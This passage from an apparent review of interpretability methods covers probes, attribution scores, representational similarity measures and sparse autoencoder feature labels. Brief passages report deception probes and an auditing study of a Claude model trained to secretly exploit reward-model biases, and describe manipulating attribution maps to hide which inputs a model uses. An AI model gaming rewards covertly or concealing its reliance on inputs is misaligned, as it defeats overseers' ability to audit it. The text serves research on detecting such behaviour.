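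Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour and the title overstates the result. Tiwari and colleagues could not identify the important features from the probe's weights alone. A feature with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its activation is 0, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. When they also took activations into account, they found 16 features that changed 17.6 per cent of answers.

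It is less clear that the model was using these features as information about truth. A model that needs information about truth in order to lie should score 50 per cent, the same as guessing, without it. But removing 16 shared features lowered the model's accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. Of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which explains only part of this imbalance. The features may simply have made the model more likely to answer "True".

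In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of sensitivity measurement during training, for 12 properties in two Pythia models. Probes usually became more accurate as training went on. But for several properties, including part of speech, the model's prediction error was most sensitive to the probe's directions early in training and became less so later. Sensitivity to tiny changes is only a rough guide to whether the model uses a property, as the Gemma experiment also showed, but it evidently doesn't rise and fall with probe accuracy.

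### A removal that restored nothing

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave the language model Minerva-7B prompts that contained falsehoods, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". In 25 cases the model answered as if the falsehood were true, even though the correct name was among the ten words that its intermediate activations most strongly favoured. Removing the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases. Removing the direction of a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones changed the output in only three cases and never restored the correct answer.

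The researchers conclude that information a probe can decode does not necessarily control what the model does. This is right in general, but their test of it is weak. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, at 77 per cent, but they removed its direction from layers 19 to 29, where probes were only about 61 per cent accurate. The expected effect was also unclear. If the model used a signal that a premise was false, removing the signal should make it less likely to correct the falsehood, not more. A better test would remove the probe's direction at layer 10 in cases where the model had rejected the falsehood, and check whether the model then accepted it.

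### When prediction is enough

Sometimes it does not matter whether the model uses the information. A detector that flags suspicious conversations for a person to read only has to rank new cases correctly, and it can do that with information the model does not use. Similarly, Ravichander and colleagues point out that developers who pass sentence vectors to another system can use a probe to find out what information is available to that system, however it got into the vectors.

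The tokens where a probe best detects a behaviour may even be a poor place to look for its causes. When Luikham probed for spontaneous deception, balanced accuracy was 93 per cent on the tokens of the response but 53 per cent, barely above guessing, on the last token of the prompt. Yet directions calculated from that token were the most effective for making the model more or less deceptive. Someone trying to change the behaviour should therefore start with the prompt, even though a detector would work better on the response.

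If a detector relies on information the model doesn't use, further training could remove or rearrange that information without making the model worse at its task, so developers would need to test the detector again after each update. Even a good detector doesn't show that the information it detects caused the model to lie, or that removing the probe's direction would make the model honest.

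## Do attribution scores show which inputs a model relies on?

Suppose a model scores a loan application. We might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, or how much of the difference between this applicant's score and a typical one comes from income. These questions can have different answers, and each of the main attribution methods addresses only one of them.

### Three ways to score an input

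The simplest method, gradient saliency, gives each input xᵢ the score

∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the model's output. This is the rate at which the output changes when we change xᵢ by a tiny amount and keep the other inputs fixed. It therefore answers the question about small changes.

The gradient can be zero for an input that made a large difference to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

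Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by how far each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path usually gives a good approximation of the score.

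The Integrated Gradients scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. This property is called completeness. Because the method divides that change among the inputs, it answers a question like the second one about the loan.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides up a similar change in a different way. It starts from the model's average output over a set of examples, then reveals the actual inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Because that change depends on which inputs we have already revealed, SHAP averages over every possible order. With n inputs, the result is

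φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the average output when we know only the inputs in S.

The small networks described earlier output 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. We score each input against a single baseline with both inputs off. If both inputs are on, revealing a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and revealing b then lowers it back to 0, so a gets +1 and b gets −1. In the other order, the scores are swapped. Each input's average score is therefore 0, even though switching off either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

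Two complete methods can also disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the whole score, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. SHAP's averaging gives each input ½, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction in practice. Such a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong.

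Attribution scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0 because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline (xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0), even if the model recognises a zebra by its black stripes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, but they acknowledge that an image of random noise, like a black image, contains no signal. SHAP has a related problem because in practice it usually treats inputs as independent, so it may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience.

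### A bird in a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. The reasoning was the same as for comparing a probe's accuracy on trained and random networks. In the first test, they replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, so the networks could only guess on new images.

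| Method | After randomising weights | After randomising labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stayed highlighted |

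In one example, a bird's outline was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. This is partly because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black background scores zero regardless of the network, so the object's shape remains visible. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

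Later work questioned how much we can learn about the methods from these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that most test images showed one central object. A random network may respond to that object because there is little else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too, so similar maps could both be right. They therefore made images that paired, for example, an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

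Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a method can do very well on the weight test by producing random noise, because any change in the map raises the score. An accurate map may also stay partly the same when the upper layers' weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above can't either, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the network's output fell. On this test, Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

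Sundararajan and colleagues had already described a weakness in that comparison. When we cover part of an image, the output may fall because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on, not because the network relied on the covered part. The objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation tests alone, but they don't weaken the original warning that a map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing useful. Both groups of critics agree that a useful map has to depend on the model.

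### Changing the map but not the answer

Someone can also alter an attribution map deliberately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes 2019 work in which Dombrowski and colleagues constructed inputs that changed the map arbitrarily but left the model's output unchanged.

A function with one input shows how this can happen with gradients. Let f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which is a straight line with a tiny, rapid ripple. Its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x). At x = 0 the gradient is 11, and at x = 0.00314 it is about −9, although the output has changed by only about 0.003. Both gradients are correct, but neither is much use for predicting how f changes over the distances we would care about.

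Someone might exploit this to hide a model's use of an applicant's postcode, for example. The manipulation also shows that, even without an adversary, an attribution map can depend on details of the input that don't affect the model's answer.

### One score for two opposite models

The attribution score can also stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. Take two models with a single input:

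f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Any complete method therefore gives x a score of 1 in both models. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4x = −1. If we increase x to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Someone who took the positive score to mean that increasing x would raise the output would be wrong about g.

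A score of zero can be just as misleading. If we move the baseline to 0.5, the score for g becomes g(1) − g(0.5) = 1 − 1 = 0, even though g still falls when we increase x.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.
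- The baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that we are asking about.
- The model could belong to a rich class, in which a model can behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units generally meet this condition.

Suppose we use the score to decide whether the output rises or falls near the input. Our rule has two success rates, one for models that rise and one for models that fall, and we take the worst case for each. The theorem says that

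success rate if rising + success rate if falling ≤ 1

A coin toss gets ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution score can guarantee better results than random guessing. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours near the input.

The proof generalises the example of f and g. With one input, completeness makes the score equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. We can fix any behaviour near x, then adjust the function away from x until the baseline average gives whatever score we want. A function that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore get the same score, so no rule that uses only the score can tell them apart.

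This rules out a guarantee, but the scores might still work on real networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables such as credit records and three of images. They tested whether the scores could show if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output depended noticeably on the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tables. No method did well on images, though those tests concerned single pixels, and people usually read heat maps by region.

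People use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to answer these questions, although the methods were arguably never meant for that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

They recommend stating exactly what we want to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, we can raise the income and look at the new output. This takes few trials for one input. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to detect an effect of at least 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials would detect it about 92 per cent of the time. For ten inputs that can change together, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, a similar detection rate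 takes roughly 20,000 trials. We can't test every combination of words in a long document, so we still need some way to choose which changes to try.

### Attention weights

Transformers seem to provide importance scores for free. An attention head produces a weighted sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where each vᵢ is a vector computed from one token and the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Many researchers treated a high weight as a sign that the model was relying on that token. In 2019 Jain and Wallace criticised this practice and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied, in a debate that Barez and colleagues compare to earlier ones about saliency maps.

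A high attention weight alone doesn't show that a model relies on a token. If two tokens' vectors, v₁ and v₂, are equal, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between them changes neither the sum nor the output. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its vector is zero. Still, the model did compute one particular set of weights, and the existence of another set with the same result doesn't show that the actual weights played no part.

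The weights also cover only part of the computation. In later layers, the vector at "France" already contains information from other tokens, so a high weight there may have little to do with the word "France". According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), researchers generally consider raw attention weights unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour.

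Attention weights can still be useful with some calibration. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) deleted earlier tokens from a language model's context and measured the effect on its output. They then learned how much to count each attention head's weights when predicting those effects. The resulting scores were about as good as those from methods that need many deletions for every new text, and they took much less computation. Simply averaging the weights across heads is unreliable, so the improvement came from calibrating them against the measured effects of deleting tokens.

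### Testing scores on language models

To evaluate attribution on language models, researchers usually delete or mask the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes, or keep only those words and check whether the output stays the same. They call a method faithful if its scores match these effects. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the literature measures faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. One of them checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, a test that a complete method passes automatically.

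The details of the test can also favour one method over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a common test that keeps more of a word's information the higher the word's score is. Methods with higher average scores therefore keep more of the text, which makes the comparison unfair. When the researchers made every method keep the same expected amount, some tests still favoured methods that identified a few words sufficient to produce the answer, while others favoured methods that identified a broad set of contributing words.

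*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a dilemma in these tests. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they don't predict what happens when a whole word is deleted. Deleting or masking words measures the effect of a realistic change, but the resulting text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. One solution is to train the model on masked text, so that the test inputs resemble its training data.

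A language model may also have learned the answer in training. If we delete the sentence in a biography that gives Einstein's birthplace, the model may still write "Ulm". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that this prior knowledge limited the effect of removing sentences for every method it tested. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the sentence when it was there.

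Recent results are mixed. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning, where a word in the prompt may affect the answer only through the intermediate text. Its method traces influence through that text. On two datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, attribution methods performed better with this tracing than without it in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. This is consistent evidence that ignoring the reasoning makes attribution worse, but it comes from the method's designers and doesn't show how accurate the improved scores are.

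*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found less encouraging results when it compared scores for 116 SAE features inside a model with the effects of steering the model along those features. In the experiment's linear version, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of a feature's effect and at −0.05 with its direction. The weights of a linear probe correlated better with direction, at 0.41. The attribution scores were therefore a modest guide to which features to investigate, but no guide to whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. These results are for internal features and may not carry over to words in a prompt.

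Attribution has worked best as a way to find things to check, which doesn't require trusting the scores without further evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend it for triage, debugging and initial audits. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that classified questions, the scores suggested that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A developer could test this by changing the name. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their scores to remove less important parts of a text before a model answered questions about it, and the answers improved.

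### From inputs to representations

Even a perfectly accurate input score would reveal little about what happens between the input and the output. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks get the same scores whenever they compute the same function, even if they compute it differently. This makes sense for finding out which inputs affect the output, but it means the scores can't distinguish between different internal representations that produce the same function.

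With both inputs off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore gives the difference network and the counting network identical scores on all four input combinations, and so does SHAP. Yet only the counting network keeps track of how many inputs are on.

The same is true of the heat map for "Paris is in France". Even if it correctly shows that the model relies on "Paris" and "France", the model could be looking up where Paris is or only checking how often the two names occur together, because either method uses both words.

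## Do similar activations imply similar computation?

To study what happens between the input and the output, researchers look at the activations themselves, usually after summarising them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Researchers often plot activations along the first two components. If the points form clusters, such as one for animals and one for tools, researchers may conclude that the network organises its inputs by the property that distinguishes the clusters.

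Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems whose units don't correspond, such as a network and a brain. We give both systems the same inputs and, within each system, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. This produces two tables of distances, and the RSA score is the correlation between them:

RSA = corr(d₁(i, j), d₂(i, j))

Here d₁(i, j) is the distance between the first system's activations for inputs i and j, and the correlation is taken over all pairs of inputs. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a table of these distances as summarising which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises. In an influential study described in *Representational maps in the brain*, Kriegeskorte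 and colleagues used RSA to compare brain scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how two systems arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y contain their activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the strongest patterns of variation in the two systems match. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to ask whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar representations. Both measures remain in use. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses them to check its comparisons between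 vision models and the brain.

We can try RSA and CKA on the difference network and the counting network described earlier. These are the distances between their hidden activations:

| Pair of inputs | Difference network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2.24 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
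| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation is −0.87 and the CKA score is 0.04, although the outputs are identical on all four inputs. Networks can also compute different functions with identical hidden activations. For example, changing the difference network's output from u + v to u − v changes the function it computes but leaves the activations of its hidden units, u and v, the same.

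### Variance is not importance

Suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network's activations are (10a, b), and its output is a × b. The variance is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the first principal component accounts for 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of the total. But knowing a alone doesn't help predict the output, which is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, depending on b.

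A second network whose activations contain only 10a can't compute the product because it has lost b, but the CKA score between it and this network is 0.99995. This network can still use b despite its small scale, because the next layer can multiply b by a larger weight.

In trained networks, too, one feature can explain much more of the variance in activations than another that the network needs equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, so the networks needed both equally, and they learned to report both perfectly on new lists. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan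 and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, a network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

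But the network did use the hard feature. Pushing its activations along that feature's direction could reverse every hard answer without changing any easy ones. This took a smaller push than reversing the easy answers did, as we would expect if the activations vary less along the hard feature's direction.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Networks can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which can spread its variance over different directions. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs.

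Common features also took up more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally took up more variance than later ones. But the easiest feature doesn't always take up the most variance. In one experiment with pictures of single objects, shape took up more variance than colour in a ResNet image classifier, even though the model learned colour faster.

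These biases affect RSA. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The high score reflects a real similarity, because both sets of networks compute the easy feature. But in another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

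### One function, many geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much hidden activations can vary in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

y = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, the hidden activation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. The distances between activations stay the same if Q is a rotation, but stretching one direction tenfold changes them and can also change the results of PCA, RSA and CKA.

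The hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores, so its activations can vary even more. One network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, but its activations for those items formed the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues then changed networks' weights in random steps that left the outputs unchanged. RSA scores between networks with the same function fluctuated unpredictably. A linear decoder trained on the initial activations soon became inaccurate. How well regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on whether the networks carried irrelevant information, and much less on whether they computed the same thing.

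Nonlinear networks have similar freedom because they can also contain hidden units that don't affect the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units. It proves that, with enough units, networks that compute the same function can have RSA scores arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 against any reference system. This generally holds when there are fewer test images than pixels in each image, as in many experiments. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce such networks.

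The geometry can change even without spare units. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction, each responding most strongly to a different one. If their preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of those directions activates only one neuron, so the activations for north and east have a dot product of 0. If we rotate all four preferences by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two neurons and share one, and the dot product rises to 0.5. We can recover the direction perfectly from either set of neurons.

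### Noise narrows the options

Many of these alternatives would work badly if the weights were slightly unreliable. Take a network with one hidden unit whose output should equal its input, so that w₁w₂ = 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Noise in the input affects both versions equally, because it is multiplied by w₁w₂ either way. But if the input is +1 or −1 and we add independent noise with variance σ² to each weight, the average squared error is

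σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

For small σ, this is about 2σ² with the equal weights and about 100σ² with the unequal ones.

Braun and colleagues proved a general version for their linear networks. Resistance to weight noise forces the hidden activations to reflect the task, while resistance to input noise and accuracy on new data do not. Resistance to weight noise favours small hidden activations and small output weights. The solutions that resist it best differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same table of distances and RSA can compare them reliably. In experiments with nonlinear digit-recognition networks, weight noise also harmed networks with rescaled, duplicated or unnecessary hidden units more than it harmed the original networks.

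This might explain why separately trained networks often develop similar activations, since training often favours small weights. But a researcher who relies on this explanation needs evidence that the networks being compared are close to such solutions.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

The most extreme separation between activations and computation comes from homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues discuss it in *Representation biases*. We can see how it works in a toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, we choose a secret odd number p and compute

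c = m + 2r + pq

where r and q are random whole numbers and r is small. To decrypt c, we divide it by p and check whether the remainder is odd.

Let p be 101. We could encrypt a 1 as 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another 1 as 1 + 10 + 404 = 415. Their product is 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77 when divided by 101. Because 77 is an odd number, the product decrypts to 1, the correct answer to 1 × 1. Someone who saw only 714 and 415 would have no obvious way to tell that they stood for the same bit.

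A system can therefore compute systematically with information that no simple probe or similarity measure would reveal. There is no evidence that neural networks do this, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The need for efficiency may push both brains and networks towards simpler formats.

### When similarity is informative

RSA and CKA still usefully describe how a system arranges a particular set of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights, where earlier measures failed. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective strongly influenced whether similarities between models carried over from one dataset to another, while architecture and size mattered less. So the scores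 can reflect something about how a model learned.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested representational similarity analysis (RSA) on vowels, whose acoustic arrangement researchers can measure without using the models under test. Across fifteen languages, the median correlation with that arrangement was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple sound features and 0.50 for untrained networks. But changing which vowels were compared shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while the advantage being measured was 0.0545. A better formula can't solve this problem, because researchers choose the inputs and categories before applying any formula.

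Agreement across many models may be better evidence of similar computation than a single score. In vision, hearing and language, networks that perform better tend to predict brain responses better. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that this happens because harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. They prove that if two networks have no redundant units and solve a sufficiently demanding task, a linear match between their final layers generally means their earlier layers match too, down to individual units. They acknowledge that duplicated units can still distort RSA and CKA, and propose corrections.

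Theiss and colleagues reply that harder tasks do not necessarily leave fewer possible solutions if networks also grow larger and have more units than they need. Yamins and Nayebi agree that their theorem depends on networks being minimal and that researchers still have to test whether real networks are. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the systems could instead score as similar because they all learn the same easy features, and these features dominate the scores. Comparing the systems with networks trained only on the easy features could help separate the two explanations.

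### Evidence for a shared function

To claim that two systems compute something in the same way, we need to specify what they compute and check that both do so on varied inputs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained some digit classifiers with an extra penalty that made individual neurons specialise in particular digits. These specialised networks had almost the same similarity scores as ordinary ones (0.961 and 0.958 on RSA, and 0.976 for both on CKA). But they correctly identified 28.2 per cent of heavily blurred digits, compared with 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks. The similarity scores did not reflect this small difference in accuracy.

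We also need to know whether later layers use the activations in the same way. One test is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA scores could differ substantially from stitching results. Successful stitching shows that the later layers can use the translated activations, but the two networks may still have originally used their activations in different ways.

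The network computing a × b uses b, even though b accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. An intervention would show this, because changing the sign of b always reverses the output. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often use PCA or regression to choose what to change, so they might never test b.

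## Can labels and descriptions assigned to activations be trusted?

Similarity scores compare activations without showing what they contain. To put the contents into words, researchers mainly either split activations into many small features and name each one, or train a language model to describe a whole activation in sentences. Because anyone can read these labels and descriptions, it's easy to forget that they are guesses by a person or another model.

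### How a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation h, computes a strength αᵢ for each feature in its dictionary, and uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

α = ReLU(Wh + c)

ĥ = m + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Training adjusts W, c, m and the feature directions φᵢ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature the SAE uses and is scaled by λ. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each activation.

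This formula does not depend on what the original model does with the activation. Suppose a concept has a direction of its own and is present at strength s. Its share of the loss is (s − α)² + λα, which is smallest when α = s − λ/2, or when α = 0 if s is no larger than λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE records a concept of strength 10 as 9 and drops a concept of strength 1. It would therefore drop b from the activations (10a, b) in the earlier example, although that network depends on b as much as on a.

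The penalty can also merge concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0), "city" has the direction (0, 1), and an activation containing both is (1, 1). Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. A single feature along (1, 1)/√2 rebuilds the same activation with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. If "French" and "city" nearly always appear together in the training texts, the SAE will do better with one "French city" feature, even if the model handles the two concepts separately.

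### From examples to a name

To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model proposes a name based on them, such as "French cities". Another language model then uses only the name to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In a version that takes less compute, the model only has to identify which texts in a mixed set activate the feature.

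A high score is evidence that the name predicts when the feature activates. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often want to draw the stronger conclusion that the feature corresponds to the concept in the name. A different name might predict the same activations equally well, and the score doesn't measure whether the feature affects the model's output.

The choice of test texts can also inflate a label's score. Suppose a feature activates on one text in a thousand, and its label matches 95 per cent of the texts that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, the label would be 95 per cent accurate. But in a million ordinary texts, it would match 950 that activate the feature and 49,950 that don't, so fewer than 2 per cent of the matching texts would activate the feature.

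Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the label suggested by a neuron's strongest examples can depend on the dataset. The sentences that most activated a single neuron in BERT seemed to share one simple theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. One cause was that each dataset covered only a narrow range of English. For example, a neuron might compute x + y, where x measures how legal a text sounds and y measures how medical it sounds. Its strongest examples would make it look like a detector of legal language in a collection of contracts, where y hardly varies, and a detector of medical language in a collection of patient records, where x hardly varies.

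### Names for features of random networks

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and on trained ones from the Pythia family. In many settings, features from the two kinds of network had similar naming scores, and the SAEs reconstructed their activations about equally well.

The names may even have been right. Token vectors still differ after passing through random layers, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "Paris", and the name "the word Paris" will predict its activations very well. That would not show that the network had learned something about Paris. A defender of SAEs could fairly reply that the method found real structure in its data, and that the naming score was never a test of whether training produced that structure.

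Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. One measure of abstractness is the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature. If only "Paris" activates it, the entropy is zero. If "Paris", "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lille" each account for a quarter of its activations, the entropy is 2 bits, and the feature is harder to explain by the token vectors alone. But four equally common, unrelated words would also give 2 bits, so to count as abstract, a feature needs both high entropy and a label that fits.

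Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones, as in the search for interpretable features in individual dimensions described earlier. A random network's score shows how much of a trained network's score we should ignore, but it doesn't make every such result worthless.

### Are the features useful?

If SAE features match the concepts a model works with, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets. They compared classifiers that used SAE features with ordinary probes on the raw activations, including with few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance.

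This test suits probes better than SAEs, because it supplies labels for the property of interest. SAEs are attractive because they might reveal something that nobody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that purpose. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases secretly, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to work out why the model behaved this way.

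An SAE trained on general text did not reliably help the auditor. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the fake documents, but someone auditing a real model might not know which documents to include.

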